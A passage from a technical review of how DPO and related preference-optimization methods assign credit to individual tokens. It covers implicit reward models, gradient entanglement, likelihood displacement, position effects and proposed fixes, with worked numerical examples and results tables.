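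Δr ≈ ησ(−m)β² [ Σₖ Σₗ ρ⁺ₖₗ ⟨h̄ₖ, h⁺ₗ⟩ − Σₖ Σₗ ρ⁻ₖₗ ⟨h̄ₖ, h⁻ₗ⟩ ],

where h̄ₖ is the hidden state just before token k of ȳ, and h⁺ₗ and h⁻ₗ are the states before token l of the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient ρ is the inner product of two vectors of the form e_v − p, one for each token, so it lies between −2 and 2. It is positive when the two tokens are the same and can be negative when they differ, especially if each is likely in the other's place.

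Suppose that at one position the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread thinly over other words. If "yes" is the chosen token, its coefficient is 0.49 with itself and −0.41 with "certainly", so the chosen term lowers the synonym's reward almost as much as it raises the reward of "yes". If "no" is the rejected token at the same position, its term offsets part of that decrease. The combined coefficients are +0.80 for "yes" and −0.20 for both "certainly" and "nope", so the update doesn't distinguish between the two words that weren't in the pair.

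Their theorem on unseen tokens generalizes this. It assumes fixed hidden states, training responses of one token each, a sufficiently small learning rate, and a training set that both models can fit perfectly. Gradient descent then never changes the output vector of a token that is missing from the training responses, so the implicit model's reward difference between two such tokens stays at zero for any prompt. Ties count as half correct, which makes its accuracy on unseen tokens exactly 0.5 throughout training. The explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly if the maximum-margin separator between the chosen and rejected hidden states in the training data does, so its success depends on how well the pretrained hidden states are organized.

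A synonym could gain through changes in the hidden states, but the theorem holds those states fixed, so it leaves open what happens in ordinary training. The experiments train all the parameters. In the first, four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it, from four handwritten responses of each kind. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

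That is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking. The wording may be partly responsible. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My response would be", and two of the four disagreeing responses in training begin with "My judgement". An implicit model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" at the start of a response would wrongly penalize the paraphrases of agreement. This would still be reliance on surface tokens, but the size of the failure would be specific to these sentences.

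### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models from 2024 on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5 at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 at 1 and 3 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses in 200 test pairs or translated them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that had changed the meaning. The table gives the mean accuracy over the six models, with three training runs each.

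| Test set | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

The explicit models are more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback, including the original wording. They beat the implicit models in every comparison on paraphrases, in 72% of comparisons on French, and in 89% on Spanish. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy about equally for both kinds, by 0.065 for explicit models and 0.067 for implicit ones, and translation lowers it more for the explicit models. The chat results are therefore clearer evidence that implicit models are less accurate overall than that they are especially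 sensitive to rewording. Razin and colleagues reply that even the original test set is a shift in wording, since its responses resemble the training data in content but use different tokens.

Their mathematics experiment is stronger evidence. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit models both reached an accuracy of 0.97 on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same domain with different wording, the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit ones 0.515.

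When the domain changes, explicit models' advantage disappears or reverses. In the chat experiment, implicit models averaged 0.720 on mathematics and code, compared with 0.621 for explicit models. Reliance on tokens can't explain this, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. The overall pattern held when they changed the learning rate or β, removed the reference model from the implicit reward, or averaged the explicit model's hidden states over the whole response.

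### A rival explanation

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to generate correct ones. Some researchers had proposed that these models rank poorly because the same probabilities both rank and generate responses, so the model would have to learn both skills where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. But an implicit model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that almost never wrote a correct answer before training would still almost never write one.

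One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether a model must learn to generate correct responses in order to rank them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start, and it is easy to check but hard to find. The chosen responses were valid cycles in graphs with ten vertices, and the rejected ones were invalid orderings. On new graphs, an implicit reward model built from Pythia-1B reached an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the explicit model's 0.980. Yet the implicit model couldn't produce a valid cycle for any graph in the training or test sets. Learning to rank therefore doesn't require learning to generate, which removes the main argument for the rival explanation. However, the test covers only one small model and an artificial task.

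### Should credit go to larger units?

If tokens divide words arbitrarily, one could assign credit to words or phrases instead. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *MA-RLHF* with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers most often pair with a separate reward model. Standard PPO weights each token's gradient by an estimated advantage, which measures how much better the outcome is than expected at that point. MA-RLHF treats a group of consecutive tokens as a single action, called a macro action, with one advantage and one joint probability. Chai and colleagues describe this as reversing tokenization, because it reassembles larger units from subword pieces.

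Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, from 2024, learned faster this way. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the smaller model needed 1,700 updates to reach a reward score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. Its final score was 1.41, compared with 0.84 for ordinary PPO, and the larger model's was 2.47, compared with 1.90. Human judges preferred the new summaries in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger. For dialogue, the figures were 52% and 56%. Each percentage is based on 50 examples, too few to distinguish the dialogue results from an even split. In code generation, where the reward came from a compiler rather than a preference model, the larger model's share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

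Restoring whole words probably explains little of the gains. By default, a macro action is a fixed number of tokens, so it can begin or end in the middle of a word. Chai and colleagues also tried groups that followed the grammar of the sentence, but these earned lower reward scores than the fixed groups. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that grouping tokens leaves fewer actions between each action and the reward at the end. On summarization, the reward score was highest when the entire response was one action, although groups of five tokens did best when GPT-4 was the judge.

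Grouping tokens also doesn't correct the imbalance within a word. The gradient of a group's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so an uncertain first piece still receives most of the gradient. Grouping has no effect on standard DPO, because a response's log-probability is the same whether it is summed by token, word or sentence. The choice of unit matters only when a method weights units differently, clips them separately or averages over them.

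Later papers still disagree about how large the units should be. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) criticizes predefined macro actions as too coarse to adapt to meaning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) warns that rewards for single tokens may be too noisy and suggests pooling them into sentences or reasoning steps. *ARCA* (2026) groups MA-RLHF with GSPO, a reinforcement learning method that moves clipping from the token to the whole response, and considers the unit of optimization as important as the definition of the reward. Another option is to collect preferences about smaller units. Liu and colleagues' survey describes two methods, Step-DPO and SCDPO, that train on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps. The label applies to a much shorter stretch of text, although DPO still divides the gradient token by token within each step.

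## How position in the response changes the update

Any preference pair has three parts: a shared prefix (which may be empty), the first token where the two responses differ, and the text that follows. In the third part, the two responses have different contexts even where their words are the same. In the Apollo pair, the prefix ends with "196", the first difference is the last digit of the year, and the phrase about the astronauts follows. The DPO loss has no term for position, but a token's gradient depends on its context, so the update differs across the three parts.

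### The shared prefix

As in the Apollo pair, the terms for a shared prefix cancel in the DPO loss, so their gradients cancel too. The cancellation is exact for any network at any stage of training, as long as the network computes both copies the same way. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would introduce small differences.

In variants of DPO that give the two responses different factors, the updates to a shared prefix no longer cancel. Suppose a length-normalized loss compares a chosen response of 50 tokens with a rejected one of 100. Each prefix token then has a factor of w/50 from the chosen response and −w/100 from the rejected one, for a net upward push of w/100. CPO's extra term for the chosen response also pushes the prefix up.

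Even in plain DPO, the prefix probabilities can change, because the rest of the pair alters parameters that the prefix also uses. Yuan and colleagues analyze this for responses that differ only in their last token, in a model whose output vectors are the only trainable part. If the model initially finds the two last tokens equally likely, the log-probability of the whole chosen response changes in proportion to

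‖h‖² + ⟨A, b⁺ − b⁻⟩,

where h is the hidden state before the last token, A is the sum of the prefix tokens' gradients, and b⁺ and b⁻ are the gradients of the two last tokens. The first term is the gain at the last token. The second is the change in the prefix, which can be negative and tends to be larger for a longer prefix. A long prefix can therefore lose more than the last token gains. Both responses contain the prefix, so the loss affects them equally and leaves the margin unchanged.

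Long shared prefixes occur mainly when one response is an edited copy of the other. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train on pairs of structured records that differ in only a few labels. They criticize DPO for spreading its gradient over tokens that don't matter. Because the gradients from a shared prefix cancel, this problem is limited to the text after the first difference.

### The first difference

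At the first token where the two responses differ, such as the last digit of the year in the Apollo pair, the chosen and rejected tokens together contribute an update of w(e₊ − e₋) to the logits, where e₊ and e₋ are their one-hot vectors. This raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount.

The probabilities respond less evenly. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the current probabilities of the two tokens. The gradient of log π(v) with respect to the logits is e_v − p, so a small step of size η on the logits gives these changes:

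- Chosen token: ηw(e₊ − p)·(e₊ − e₋) = ηw(1 − p⁺ + p⁻)
- Rejected token: ηw(e₋ − p)·(e₊ − e₋) = −ηw(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)
- Any other token: ηw(p⁻ − p⁺)

The expression 1 − p⁺ + p⁻ is never negative, so the step cannot lower the chosen token's probability. In the Apollo pair, where the 9 starts at probability 0.40 and the 8 at 0.50, the log-probabilities change by +1.1 for the 9, −0.9 for the 8 and +0.1 for every other token, in units of ηw. Once the 9 has risen to 0.89 and the 8 has fallen to 0.04, the changes are +0.15, −1.85 and −0.85. By then the update mostly lowers the probability of other tokens, including digits that appear in neither answer.

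Yuan and colleagues' main text gives the change at the chosen token as 1 + p⁺ − p⁻, but the signs of the two probabilities are reversed. Their appendix has the correct expression. This error would change the Apollo value from 1.1 to 0.9 but not its direction.

### Identical text after the difference

The same paper contains a theorem that follows a chosen response through one DPO step, position by position. It makes three assumptions:

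- The two responses have the same length and differ in a single token in the middle.
- The model consists of a separate row of logits for each position, and training adjusts those logits directly.
- After the difference, each shared token is at least as probable in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and every other token in the vocabulary is at most as probable.

Under these assumptions, the tokens before the difference do not move, and the differing token rises by the amount derived above. Each later token in the chosen response changes by

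ηw(e − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0,

where e is the one-hot vector of the shared token, and p and q are the next-token distributions in the chosen and rejected responses. The later tokens therefore stay level or fall, although they belong to the preferred answer.

Suppose, for example, that the word "aboard" has a probability of 0.8 after the right year and 0.6 after the wrong one, and that a single alternative has the rest. The chosen response raises the logit of "aboard" by 0.2, in units of w, and the rejected response lowers it by 0.4, because the word is less predictable there. The net effect is to change the log-probability of "aboard" in the chosen response by −0.08, in units of ηw. It would take 14 such words to cancel the gain of 1.1 at the digit. This is why the theorem predicts a larger fall for responses with a longer shared ending.

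The proof also assumes, without the theorem stating it, that both responses use the same row of logits at each position after the token where they differ. This is what lets it subtract the two gradients position by position. The contexts at those positions are different, so a model with freely adjustable logits would have a separate row for each. The rejected response then couldn't affect the chosen one, and "aboard" would gain 0.08.

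A real network lies between these extremes. If a fraction κ of the rejected push carries over to the chosen context, the change in the example is 0.08 − 0.16κ. The word therefore loses probability when κ is greater than one half, which is plausible for contexts that differ in one digit. The direction of the change also depends on the assumed probabilities. With a single alternative, as here, a word that is more probable after the wrong year than after the right one gains probability even when the contexts share all their logits.

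### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small (2019). The prompts were short statements from a dataset of tweets, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The chosen response named the correct sentiment, and the rejected response was the same except that it named the opposite one. After SFT, they ran DPO on four versions of the dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

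| Version | Chosen response for a positive statement | Chosen log-probability | Similarity of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Rose | Soon negative |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Fell | Positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell further | Positive and higher |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | Did not rise | Measured token by token |

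In a token-by-token comparison of gradients for one pair of responses with a shared prefix and suffix, the similarity between "positive" and "negative" was below zero, while the shared words had much higher values, some close to 1. Words before the difference must have a similarity of 1 because their gradients are identical. The words after it are more informative, because high similarity there means that much of the downward push on those words in the rejected response also affects them in the chosen one.

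The results agree with the theorem, but they don't show that the suffix caused the fall. The reported log-probabilities cover whole responses, so we can't tell which tokens became less likely. The stock answers may also have contributed. If SFT used the same wording, the suffix's probability was probably already close to 1, so it could fall but hardly rise. Yuan and colleagues also report that their general condition for a falling chosen response, which concerns the entanglement of the two gradients, did not hold in the suffix cases, even though the probability fell. They suspect that the approximation for small steps was too loose.

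### Do early tokens change more?

Two independently written responses usually diverge within a few words and never return to the same text, so we can conclude little about them from the theorem. To see how training affects different positions in ordinary responses, researchers give the same text to a model before and after training and compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position.

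In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the divergence between Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024) and their respective chat versions, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was far higher over the first few answer tokens than later on. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report values for Llama 3.1 8B (2024) of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones, on requests from the same collection.

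These comparisons cover all the training between a base model and a chat model, including SFT. They also use harmful requests, and the first experiment uses answers that a chat model would rarely write. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of DPO by comparing three chat models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-NeMo 12B) with versions that had also gone through DPO. In all three, the divergence was again largest at the start of the response and gradually declined.

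More recent safety training has produced other patterns. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes concentration in the first few tokens as the norm. However, its own model writes an assessment of the conversation and then a decision token before it responds. The divergence peaks around that token, where the model commits to how it will respond. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models with automatically checkable rewards, reports a divergence that stays high at later positions on safety prompts and low throughout on general ones. Neither method is DPO, but both results show that the divergence does not have to be concentrated at the start.

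### Why late tokens may change less

Position in the response affects the update partly because the push on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The next token tends to get easier to predict as the response goes on, so this factor tends to shrink.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much late positions in a response contribute to SFT and DPO updates. They assume that from some position on, the model gives every next token in the response a probability above 1 − ε. If the gradient of the logits has a norm of at most C, the gradient of the next-token distribution at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε) at the start of training. As ε approaches zero, their contribution to the update also approaches zero.

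Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of the theorem. They used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off. The theorem needs probabilities near 1, but Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. At an average probability of 0.5, the average of 1 − p is also 0.5, so late tokens would still get half of the largest possible push. Shao and colleagues found probabilities of up to 0.9 at late positions in 1,000 samples, which would reduce the push to a tenth of the maximum. Predictability therefore explains why the push declines, but the size of the decline depends on the model and the text.

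Repetition may add to the effect. The first token of every response comes right after a prompt, and many responses open with the same few words, so updates from different pairs can accumulate there, while later contexts are nearly all different. KL divergence measures the accumulated change, so it can be large at early positions even if no single pair has an unusually large gradient there.

### Influence on later text

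An early token can also matter because the rest of the response depends on it. Suppose a model begins its answers to some question with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and training raises the probability of "No" to 0.9. Nine in ten answers now start with "No" and continue accordingly, even if the model's predictions after either word are unchanged.

The first token's influence on later tokens doesn't make its gradient larger. At the start of training, every token in the chosen response has the factor β/2, so the push on the logits at the first position would be the same if the response ended there. An early token has a large gradient if the model gives it a low probability, and a large influence if changing it would change what follows. Many early tokens have both. For example, the choice between "Yes" and "No" may be both uncertain and consequential. But an unusual opening adjective can have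 a large gradient and hardly any influence on the rest of the response.

To explain the decline, Bach and colleagues combine the two, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they affect all later predictions, while later tokens contribute only to their own. Gradient from later predictions does flow back through the hidden states of earlier tokens. However, all positions share the model's parameters, so this gradient need not make the early tokens themselves more or less probable.

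The opening of a response may also contain much of the evidence about which answer is better. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) tests this by training reward models and DPO models on only the first part of each response. It reports that these reward models can still assess full responses effectively, and describes the early tokens as the most relevant. This concentration of evidence would be a property of the preference data, and could exist even if gradients were equally large at every position.

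### Weighting tokens by position

Shao and colleagues use the early concentration as the basis for a new loss, temporal-decay DPO. It multiplies the log-ratio of the token at position t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, before adding up the margin:

m = β Σₜ γᵗ log[ π(y⁺ₜ | …) / π_ref(y⁺ₜ | …) ] − β Σₜ γᵗ log[ π(y⁻ₜ | …) / π_ref(y⁻ₜ | …) ].

The factor on the gradient of the token at position t changes from ±w to ±wγᵗ. With γ = 0.98, a token's weight halves about every 34 positions, and a token 100 positions after another has 13% of the earlier token's weight.

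They trained the three models from their KL comparison on prompts from UltraFeedback. In the main setting, each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model selected the best and the worst as the pair. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. Their method had a higher win rate than DPO at the same β of 0.1, by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. Human judges also compared the two Gemma models on 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2. They preferred the new model on 116 prompts and the DPO model on 48, and judged 36 to be ties.

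These gains are hard to interpret because Shao and colleagues, by default, count positions from the beginning of the prompt. After a prompt of 100 tokens, the first response token has a weight of 0.13, which has the same effect on that token as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.013. The method therefore in effect reduces β as well as favoring early tokens. The results for Gemma 2 9B suggest that the lower β accounts for much of the gain.

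| Training | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 44.1% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 56.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 65.2% |
| Exponential decay, β = 0.1 | 66.4% |
| Opening of the response only | 57.4% |
| Linear decay | 59.4% |
| Power-law decay | 71.2% |

Lowering β in ordinary DPO gives nearly the same score as exponential decay. Ignoring everything after the opening barely improves on DPO at β = 0.1, which is a poor result if early tokens are what matters. The power-law version scores highest, but its answers are also the longest.

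For Llama 3 8B, lowering β closed only 2.3 of the 5.9 points between DPO and exponential decay on AlpacaEval 2, so a lower β explains only part of the gain. Shao and colleagues also tried starting the decay at the first response token, which separates position from prompt length. This version still beat DPO but did much worse than the default. Comparing this version with DPO at several values of β would show how much position contributes by itself.

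Shao and colleagues report that γ = 0.98 works best, although 0.95 gave higher Arena-Hard scores for all three models when the training data were UltraFeedback's original responses. They also report that values above 1, which favor late tokens, do harm. That harm may come partly from a larger β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. After a 100-token prompt, γ = 1.02 multiplies β by about 7. Llama 3 8B's Arena-Hard score did stay close to its starting value, at 26.2% compared with 27.6% before training.

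They also offer a theoretical argument for decay. It bounds how far a policy can fall short of the best one over H tokens when the reward per token is at most R in size:

shortfall ≤ 2R(H − g + g²D), with g = (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ).

Here g is the sum of the weights, and D is the average total variation distance (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the two policies' next-token predictions. If we treat D as fixed, the bound is lowest at g = 1/(2D). For H = 500 and D = 0.01, this gives a γ of about 0.98, but when D is below 1/(2H), the bound is lowest at γ = 1, which is ordinary DPO. Shao and colleagues conclude that some γ below 1 must be best because one part of the bound falls with γ and the other rises, but this doesn't follow when D is that small. In practice, D depends on the training, and therefore on γ, so the bound can't be used to determine the best γ in advance.

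Any fixed schedule also fails when the difference that decided the judge's preference appears late in the responses. If two solutions first differ in a calculation 300 tokens in, a γ of 0.98 gives that calculation about 0.2% of the weight of the first token. The identical tokens before it cancel, so the whole pair contributes very little to the update. The available results don't test this case, because the training pairs came from general chat. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 78.5% to 72.0% with decay and to 70.5% with DPO.

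## Why preferred responses can become less probable

Preference-based fine-tuning can lower the probability of words in the chosen response that come after its first difference from the rejected one. Sometimes the whole chosen response becomes less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data while the preference loss goes down.

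The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable, because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. Raising or lowering both log-ratios by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss falls as the gap widens, but whether the chosen response becomes more probable depends on the model and the course of training. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both ended higher than they began in one run and lower in another. With DPO on Mistral 7B (2023), both tended to fall, with the rejected one falling further.

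### Gradient entanglement

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A DPO step with learning rate η moves the parameters by ηw(g⁺ − g⁻), where w is the pair weight. To first order, the change in any log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with that step:

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ηw( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ ηw( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

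Each response's change depends on the other's gradient through ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, a dependence Yuan and colleagues named gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives ηw‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so a small step never narrows the gap. The chosen response therefore can't become less probable while the rejected one becomes more probable, which leaves three cases. The table uses illustrative numbers and gives changes in units of ηw.

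| Case | Size of ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | Example (‖g⁺‖², ‖g⁻‖², ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩) | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | Below both squared norms | 1, 4, 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Both fall | Between ‖g⁺‖² and a larger ‖g⁻‖² | 1, 4, 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Both rise | Between ‖g⁻‖² and a larger ‖g⁺‖² | 4, 1, 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

A preference pair can lower the probability of its own chosen response only if the rejected response's gradient, g⁻, is longer than the chosen response's gradient, g⁺. The probability falls exactly when the cosine similarity between the two gradients exceeds ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖, and a cosine never exceeds 1, so similarity alone is not enough. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer. One possible reason is that a longer response adds up more token gradients. Another is that training lengthens the rejected gradient, because the factor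 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, grows for rejected tokens and shrinks for chosen ones. A pair that can't lower the probability of its chosen response early in training could therefore do so later.

Training on other pairs in the batch can also lower the probability of a preferred response. Razin and colleagues derive this effect for one-token responses. Suppose the preferred response to a prompt is "Yes", and for that prompt the model also gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.3 and "Perhaps" a probability of 0.1. A pair for a different prompt prefers "Certainly" to "Perhaps". Its effect on the probability of "Yes" is proportional to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, multiplied by the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. Those inner products were positive for every pair of prompts they checked in one dataset, so the second pair would make "Yes" less probable even though it doesn't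 contain the word.

### Changing the balance between the two responses

Many proposed remedies give the chosen response more weight than the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f below 1. Raising both log-ratios by the same amount then lowers the loss, which previously depended only on their difference. The step direction becomes g⁺ − f g⁻. The next table applies this to the second case above, where both responses became less probable, and leaves the pair weight unchanged.

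| Factor f | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |

A smaller factor leaves the chosen response more probable but slows the growth of the gap, a trade-off that *DPO-Shift* also reports. If the factor is too small, the rejected response also becomes more probable. In this example, any value between 0.375 and 0.667 makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected response less probable. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm, which is equivalent to setting f to ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖, here 0.5. This choice always satisfies both conditions, but it requires computing the two responses' gradients separately. SimPO's length normalization also changes the balance between the two gradients, depending on the lengths of the responses.

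Another common remedy, used in CPO, is to add a likelihood term, −λ log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss. This adds ηλ‖g⁺‖² to the change in the chosen log-probability. In the example, the chosen log-probability rises only if λ exceeds half the pair weight. The pair weight shrinks as the margin grows but λ stays the same, so late in training the update increasingly resembles SFT on the chosen responses. The likelihood term also pushes up the rejected response's log-probability whenever ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is positive.

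DPOP, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, applies a similar correction only where it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

penalty = λ max( 0, log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x) ).

While the penalty is active, the chosen response's factor is (β + λ)σ(−m) instead of βσ(−m). The penalty also reduces the margin m, which raises σ(−m) and gives the pair more weight. Once the chosen response returns to its reference probability, the method is the same as DPO. The penalty therefore limits how far the response's probability can fall but doesn't prevent the initial decrease.

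On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen log-probability rose consistently under CPO, DPOP, SLiC-HF and RRHF, a ranking method that also has a likelihood term. The resulting models are not clearly better. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares CPO with DPO. With Pythia-2.8B (2023), CPO's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries 39.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, CPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0%, compared with 13.1% for DPO. CPO also drops the reference model, so neither difference is due to the likelihood term alone.

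### Displacement with a single token

Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, many training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed these factors by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a randomly selected prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts per setting. They kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step, to exclude unstable training. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred response's probability between any two points in training, averaged over runs, for three models from 2024.

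| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, several spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
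| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers were opposites, most of the notable gains in probability went to the chosen word with different capitalization or a leading space. A reader would hardly notice the change, even though the chosen token's probability had fallen almost to zero in Llama-3-8B. When the two answers were similar in meaning, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. Razin and colleagues call a shift to equally good responses benign and a shift to much worse ones catastrophic.

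Their explanation uses the output vectors, whose inner products with the hidden state give the logits. Consider a vocabulary of three words in two dimensions:

| Word | Output vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, −1) | 0.05 | −1 | −1.10 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.15 | +1 | +0.90 |

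To widen the margin, DPO moves the hidden state along the output vector of "No" minus that of "Never", which is (0, 1). A unit step changes each word's logit by the inner product of its output vector with (0, 1). The logit of "No" stays the same because the two negative words share the first coordinate, which cancels in the difference. The logit of "Yes" rises by 1 because its vector lies in the remaining direction. To first order, each word's log-probability changes by its logit change minus the probability-weighted average of all the changes, 0.05 × (−1) + 0.15 × 1 = 0.10, so "No" becomes less probable.

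These changes are first-order approximations, which are rough for a step as large as one unit. In the exact calculation, "No" falls from 0.80 to 0.65, "Never" falls from 0.05 to 0.015, and "Yes" rises from 0.15 to 0.33. The preference for "No" over "Never" is stronger, but "Yes" is now more than twice as likely as before.

Real output vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Razin and colleagues found that, for every model and pair in their main experiment, the difference between the two output vectors had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's vector than along it. Directions in this space often correspond to meaning, so much of the step can go toward raising the probability of words unrelated or opposed in meaning to the chosen one.

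### Why another theorem predicts a rise

A theorem by Yuan and colleagues seems to contradict this. It assumes that each response is one token long and that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens. The inner product of the gradients for the chosen and rejected tokens is then −‖h‖²/M, where h is the hidden state, so the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls.

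The theorem freezes the hidden state and trains only the output vectors. Razin and colleagues let both change. With u₊ and u₋ for the two output vectors and ū for the probability-weighted average of all output vectors, the change in the chosen token's log-probability is proportional to

⟨u₊ − ū, u₊ − u₋⟩ + (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)‖h‖².

The first term comes from changing the hidden state and the second from changing the output vectors. Only the first can be negative. Freezing the hidden state removes it, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability then cannot fall, whatever the starting probabilities. The two results are therefore consistent.

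The three-word example likewise depends on holding the output vectors fixed. Its first term is −0.10, and the second is 0.25‖h‖². The hidden state that produces probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 is about (2.2, 2.8), so the second term is about 3.2. If training updated the hidden state and the output vectors at the same learning rate, the probability of "No" would rise.

The relative size of the two terms in a real network has to be measured. All the earlier layers help move the hidden state, while the output layer holds only 4.64% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral 7B, according to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. The drops in probability in the one-token experiments show that the downward effects can outweigh the upward ones, but in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the correct one-word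 label became more probable.

### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how much a pair contributes to displacement. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

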